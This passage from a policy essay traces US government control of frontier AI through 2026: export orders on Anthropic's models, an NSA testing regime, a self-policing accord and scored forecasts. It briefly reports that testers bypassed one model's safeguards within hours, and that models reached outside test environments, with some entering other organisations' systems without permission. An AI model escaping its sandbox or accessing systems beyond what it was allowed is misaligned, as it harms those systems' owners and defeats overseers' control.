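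That resemblance ends when somebody publishes a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would fill two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer it in about four and a half hours. Copying the model would therefore be easy, though running it for many users would still take a lot of chips. So *q*, the chance that control works in the earlier model, may be high while a company is training an AI model and drop sharply once the weights are public.

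Controls on AI may therefore mainly delay others, as export limits on computers did. A delay can still be valuable if it gives software companies time to fix weaknesses before criminals can use AI to find them.

Whether a model's weights are published also determines whether anyone can separate its civilian and military uses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, give trusted customers fewer restrictions and cut off people who misuse it. This resembles GPS, which has separate military and civilian signals. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards. Leicht wants researchers to find ways to remove dangerous abilities so thoroughly that nobody can easily train them back in. If they succeed, governments will have less reason to object to open models.

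### If military value keeps up

The commercial explanation depends on civilian value outgrowing military value. For AI, both could grow together, because a better general model may write better business software, plan military logistics faster and find more weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, largely through gains in the wider economy. On this view, countries benefit most when their armed forces can draw on a strong civilian industry, and a government that held back its AI companies would weaken its own forces later. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something more sudden, such as an AI-designed weapon that disables a rival's infrastructure or reveals where its nuclear submarines are. Both could be right, with decades of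 gradual change and one or two abrupt breakthroughs.

The earlier model assumed that control was worthwhile at first and asked when it would stop being so. For AI it makes more sense to begin at the other end. Suppose that a full government takeover would destroy civilian value of *B* = 10 a year to protect military value of *M* = 1, with a chance of success of *q* = 0.8. These numbers are only illustrative. The takeover costs far more than it gains at the start, and it becomes worthwhile only after

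*t* = ln(*B*/*qM*) / (*m* − *g*) years,

where *m* and *g* are the growth rates of military and civilian value. If *m* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.3, that takes about 12.6 years. If both grow at the same rate, the lines never cross and the takeover never becomes worthwhile. Equal growth thus preserves whatever balance existed at the start, which for AI means private companies.

If a sudden breakthrough raised *M* thirteenfold, *qM* would be 10.4 and the takeover would immediately be worth its cost. Officials might also attempt a takeover if they merely believed such a breakthrough had occurred.

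Lighter controls can be worthwhile without a breakthrough. If a security review before each release destroyed only a twentieth as much civilian value as a takeover would, *B* would be 0.5, and the review would be worthwhile from the beginning even with only a 0.6 chance of working. A government can reach that conclusion while AI's commercial value is growing quickly, and without wanting to own any AI companies.

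## How has state control over advanced AI changed since 2025?

President Trump began his second term by loosening the government's rules on AI. On 20 January 2025 he revoked a 2023 order that required companies to test their models for safety and share the results. That July his administration called for fewer regulations, and in December it moved against state laws on AI. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by Gao (高, 2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a sharp turn in policy in 2026, when officials became alarmed about what the newest models could do to computer networks.

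The turn affected some of the five signs of security control much more than others.

| Sign | Early 2025 | December 2026 | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors and customers | Still mainly investors and customers | Pentagon agreements with eight companies, May 2026 |
| Who owns and runs it | Companies | Companies, but they may not disable or alter military systems without approval | Memorandum to security agencies, 5 June 2026 |
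| Who may use it | Anyone the company accepts | Usually the same, but officials have vetted early users of the strongest models | Executive Order 14409, 2 June; limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June |
| What may be published | Whatever developers choose | Largely the same | Testing framework that leaves out open models, August 2026 |
| What may be exported | Access to models sold freely abroad; advanced chips licensed | The same, but officials have shown they can stop access to a model overnight | Export order of 12 June, withdrawn 30 June |

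### Who pays for the models and who owns them

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Its known defence income is small by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full amount, if paid to OpenAI within a year, would equal about half a per cent of the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

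This comparison is rough, because $200 million was a ceiling and the Pentagon has since bought more. In May 2026 it agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the agreements without prices, and secret contracts would not appear in any public figure. But even ten times as much defence money would be about 5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI relies far more on investors, who were covering roughly half its costs, since its adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion.

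Anthropic's finances suggest that a leading developer can do without the Pentagon's business. The company lost its military business in March 2026, and by June a funding round had valued it at $965 billion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that, by the end of September, the company's planned public share offering implied a value above $2 trillion.

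The government has not tried to take over any of these companies. On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, buy from several suppliers, and get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". Agencies may develop their own systems when commercial ones are unsuitable, and officials had 90 days to plan high-security computing centres. The policy is spin-on, the military use of civilian technology, much like the Pentagon's 1994 decision to buy ordinary commercial parts.

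The White House's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Chipmakers never faced this condition. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon therefore gives up some authority over the military's version but keeps its authority over the version it sells to everyone else.

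### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That condition came three months after the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over the same question. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When it refused to drop these exceptions, Trump ordered all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), which barred the armed forces from using its models and defence contractors from using them for government work.

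The armed forces were already relying on commercial models in combat. After the American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. This reliance helps explain why officials worried that a supplier might withdraw its product or limit its use, and why Anthropic thought the contract's terms mattered.

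Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

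Businesses and private customers could still buy Claude after the designation, so it was not under security control. But the designation made refusing the Pentagon more expensive. When Intel turned down the Pentagon's chip programme in 1979, it lost only the programme's money. Anthropic also lost defence contractors' government work, and other AI companies could see what had happened.

### Executive Order 14409

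Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. He had postponed it in May, and the final version was easier on companies. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access to their new models before release, but Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order reduced this to about a month.

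*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out a process in which agencies create a classified test of how well AI models can attack or defend computers. The director of the NSA decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model" and which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, then release the model to "trusted partners" that the developer and officials have chosen together, such as operators of power or water systems.

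The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. None of this is compulsory, and Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order with the rules for other dual-use technologies, such as sensors and lasers. It identifies several weaknesses in a voluntary system. A major developer could refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might not be long enough to find a model's dangers. Government computers holding details of the most capable models would also attract hackers.

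NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejected an FDA for AI but built the "scaffolding" a compulsory system would need. Before a government can license dangerous models, it must be able to measure which ones are dangerous. The order gave that job to the NSA, which Congress had removed from the lead on civilian computer security in 1987.

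### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, with safeguards to keep ordinary customers from using those abilities.

On 9 June the leader of a testing team at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his colleagues had found a way round some of the safeguards within hours. Amazon's researchers also got information from Fable 5 that could help an attacker, and Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined.

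At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a licence before any foreigner could use either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered immigrants and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, and that night it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

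Officials used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said officials had assessed the risk themselves, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A civilian department thus carried out the most forceful act of control over AI so far, against a single company and on national security grounds, with no formal role for the Pentagon.

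Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company argued that the bypass was narrow, that other companies' models could provide similar help, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Others objected for different reasons. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China while keeping American models from Britain. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, expected Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had less sympathy for Anthropic, saying that a company that keeps advertising its product as a munition should expect officials to believe it. He also pointed out that the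 1990s controls on encryption had generally failed.

America's allies were angry too. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. The European Commission's spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Two leading French politicians called the shutdown a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support their own AI companies, such as Mistral. If customers follow that advice, export controls on American models will eventually cover a smaller share of the world's AI. Satellite makers gave a similar warning when their customers began to look for satellites without American parts.

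### Commercial cost or technical fix?

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, according to Stratfor. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, it withdrew the letter, and neither model needed an export licence after that.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that something about them had changed. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was adding classifiers, programs that check requests and block those that look dangerous, to stop more cybersecurity tasks. It admitted that these would also interrupt some harmless coding work, which it would pass to an older model. It also promised the government access to future models before release, information about misuse, and staff for joint research.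 Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which change or promise had persuaded officials.

The controls had a large commercial cost. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and the company had just filed to sell shares to the public. Lutnick himself said the review would strengthen "America's leadership in AI". But officials knew most of this when they imposed the controls on 12 June, and they kept them in place through two weeks of complaints, until Anthropic had something new to offer.

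Cost may have mattered more because of how it affected Anthropic. If Sacks's account is right, Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 when the White House asked him to. He agreed to stronger safeguards after his company had lost its newest products for more than two weeks. A business that needs foreign customers and is about to sell shares cannot resist an export order for long. Here commercial value gave the government more power over the company, the opposite of what the commercial explanation predicts.

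Most likely, officials allowed the release in return for the safeguards and promises, and the cost made both sides want to agree quickly. The episode would have supported the commercial explanation better if officials had lifted the controls without changes to the model.

### The unpublished testing framework

OpenAI avoided a similar order by accepting limits in advance. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It said it did not want such vetting to become the "long-term default".

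That day the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The order's promise not to require licences had not helped Anthropic, because Commerce had used its export control powers instead. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

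*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework for that route by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with representatives of more than a dozen companies, who were still considering whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Gao reports that the framework covers only closed models, which companies run on their own computers. Trump's advisers told the companies they would not, for now, ask for tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

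The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments. Five Democratic senators had already written to the White House to ask how officials judged models and why they had restricted Anthropic's models. Some Republicans were also uneasy. Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

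Critics have different complaints about the system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom Gao interviewed, describes "soft compliance", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more concerned about mistakes, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving nobody outside able to catch an error. The federation wants government-funded research centres to carry out independent assessments, and the civilian standards institute, NIST, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

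In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each needed official approval to reach some of its customers, which can fairly be called licensing. The term fits the rest of the industry less well, because developers of open models do not have to submit them for testing and no law punishes a company for skipping the tests. Officials also have not stopped more capable models from reaching the market. In November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available with strong safeguards and let cybersecurity and biomedical organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, which comes from the same underlying model.

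A licence would also give companies some protections that they now lack. An applicant for a satellite export licence can read which products the rules cover and plan accordingly, but an AI developer must guess what a secret test measures and whether a private letter will follow. Just Security suggests that companies may accept voluntary rules because these can give them power as well as take it away. A large developer with good contacts in the White House may prefer this system to a published law that treats it and its competitors equally.

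### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The White House responded with an agreement that put the companies in charge of their own safety.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of checks:

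1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including the risk that a model will break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

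The accord changed none of the five signs. Company directors and private auditors are not security authorities, and the companies still decide what to release. The accord also repealed nothing, so the secret framework and the export bureau's powers remained in place. Officials could still stop a release, even though Trump spoke in September like a president promoting an industry. Anyone who studied only his speeches would conclude that he was desecuritising AI.

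On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force, though the name suggests a military unit. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations.

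An intelligence chief now coordinates policy on a mainly civilian technology. This is a step towards control by the security agencies, but a small one unless the task force gets the power to approve models, spend money or give orders to companies. Trump announced no such power. His choice of Clayton matters mainly as a sign that he expects the important questions about AI to be about security.

### China's draft export controls

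On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

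The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, even though the models stayed on Anthropic's own computers. The Chinese draft would control transfers of the technology but leave its use unrestricted. A foreign customer who depends on a Chinese model through an app would therefore be safer from losing access under the draft than Anthropic's British customers were in June.

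The two governments have treated open models more alike. The American framework leaves them out for now, and China exempts those already public. Neither government could recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so both policies fit the idea that control fails where copying is easy. But the policies also have a commercial explanation, since Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft oppose early limits on open models, and Chinese developers have won users around the world by giving theirs away. China's exemption also leaves room for tighter control later, because new models might need at least a simplified licence.

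### Scoring the forecasts

Some of the forecasts can now be compared with almost two years of events.

| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leung, 2019: the state will restrict AI companies more, especially through export controls | Commerce controlled two models for 18 days and says it could act again | Held |
| Leung, 2019: such controls will work poorly on software | Anthropic shut down both models within hours | Failed for models a company runs itself; untested for open ones |
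| Leung, 2019: AI companies will divide over military work | Eight signed agreements for classified networks; Anthropic refused two uses | Partly held |
| Leung, 2019: researchers will lose influence | Researchers have no agreed measure of influence | Too vague |
| Leicht, 2025: private investors will keep paying for AI | They did, in much larger amounts | Held |
| Leicht, 2025: the next models will matter much more to the economy than to the armed forces | Officials treated them as cyberweapons | Doubtful |
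| Leicht, 2025: control by security agencies is irreversible | Commerce withdrew its order, but the NSA kept its new role | Mixed |
| Leicht, August 2026: control will advance whatever its opponents do | A voluntary accord and a task force under an intelligence chief | Too early |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Companies still fund and own frontier AI | Not yet due |
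| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025: rivals will sabotage each other's most dangerous projects | Successful sabotage might stay secret | Cannot be scored |

Leung's forecast about export controls is the most impressive of these because she made it seven years before the order on Fable 5. She expected export controls to work poorly on software because people had been able to copy and keep encryption software. But Fable 5 was a service that its owner could switch off, so the control took effect the same evening.

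She was also only partly right that companies would divide into those that work with the armed forces and those that do not. Companies disagree more about the terms of military work than about whether to do it. Anthropic, for example, had a Pentagon contract and supplied a model reportedly used in a war, but objected to only two uses.

Leicht's 2025 forecasts were more accurate about ownership than about access. Investors kept funding the companies, and the government showed no interest in taking them over. But he had expected the next models to have marginal military value, and by August 2026 he had changed his mind. The events of June are not evidence for his newer forecast, because he already knew about them when he wrote it. The forecast can be tested by whether officials go on to refuse releases often, as he expects. In the four months after he wrote, they added a task force but announced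 no new power to refuse a release.

Aschenbrenner's forecast still has up to two years to come true. Even then it will be hard to judge, because "some form" of government project could describe anything from a national laboratory to the Pentagon's existing agreements with eight companies. A stricter version of the forecast would require the government to pay for most of a frontier model's training or decide who may work on the model. The government had done neither by December 2026.
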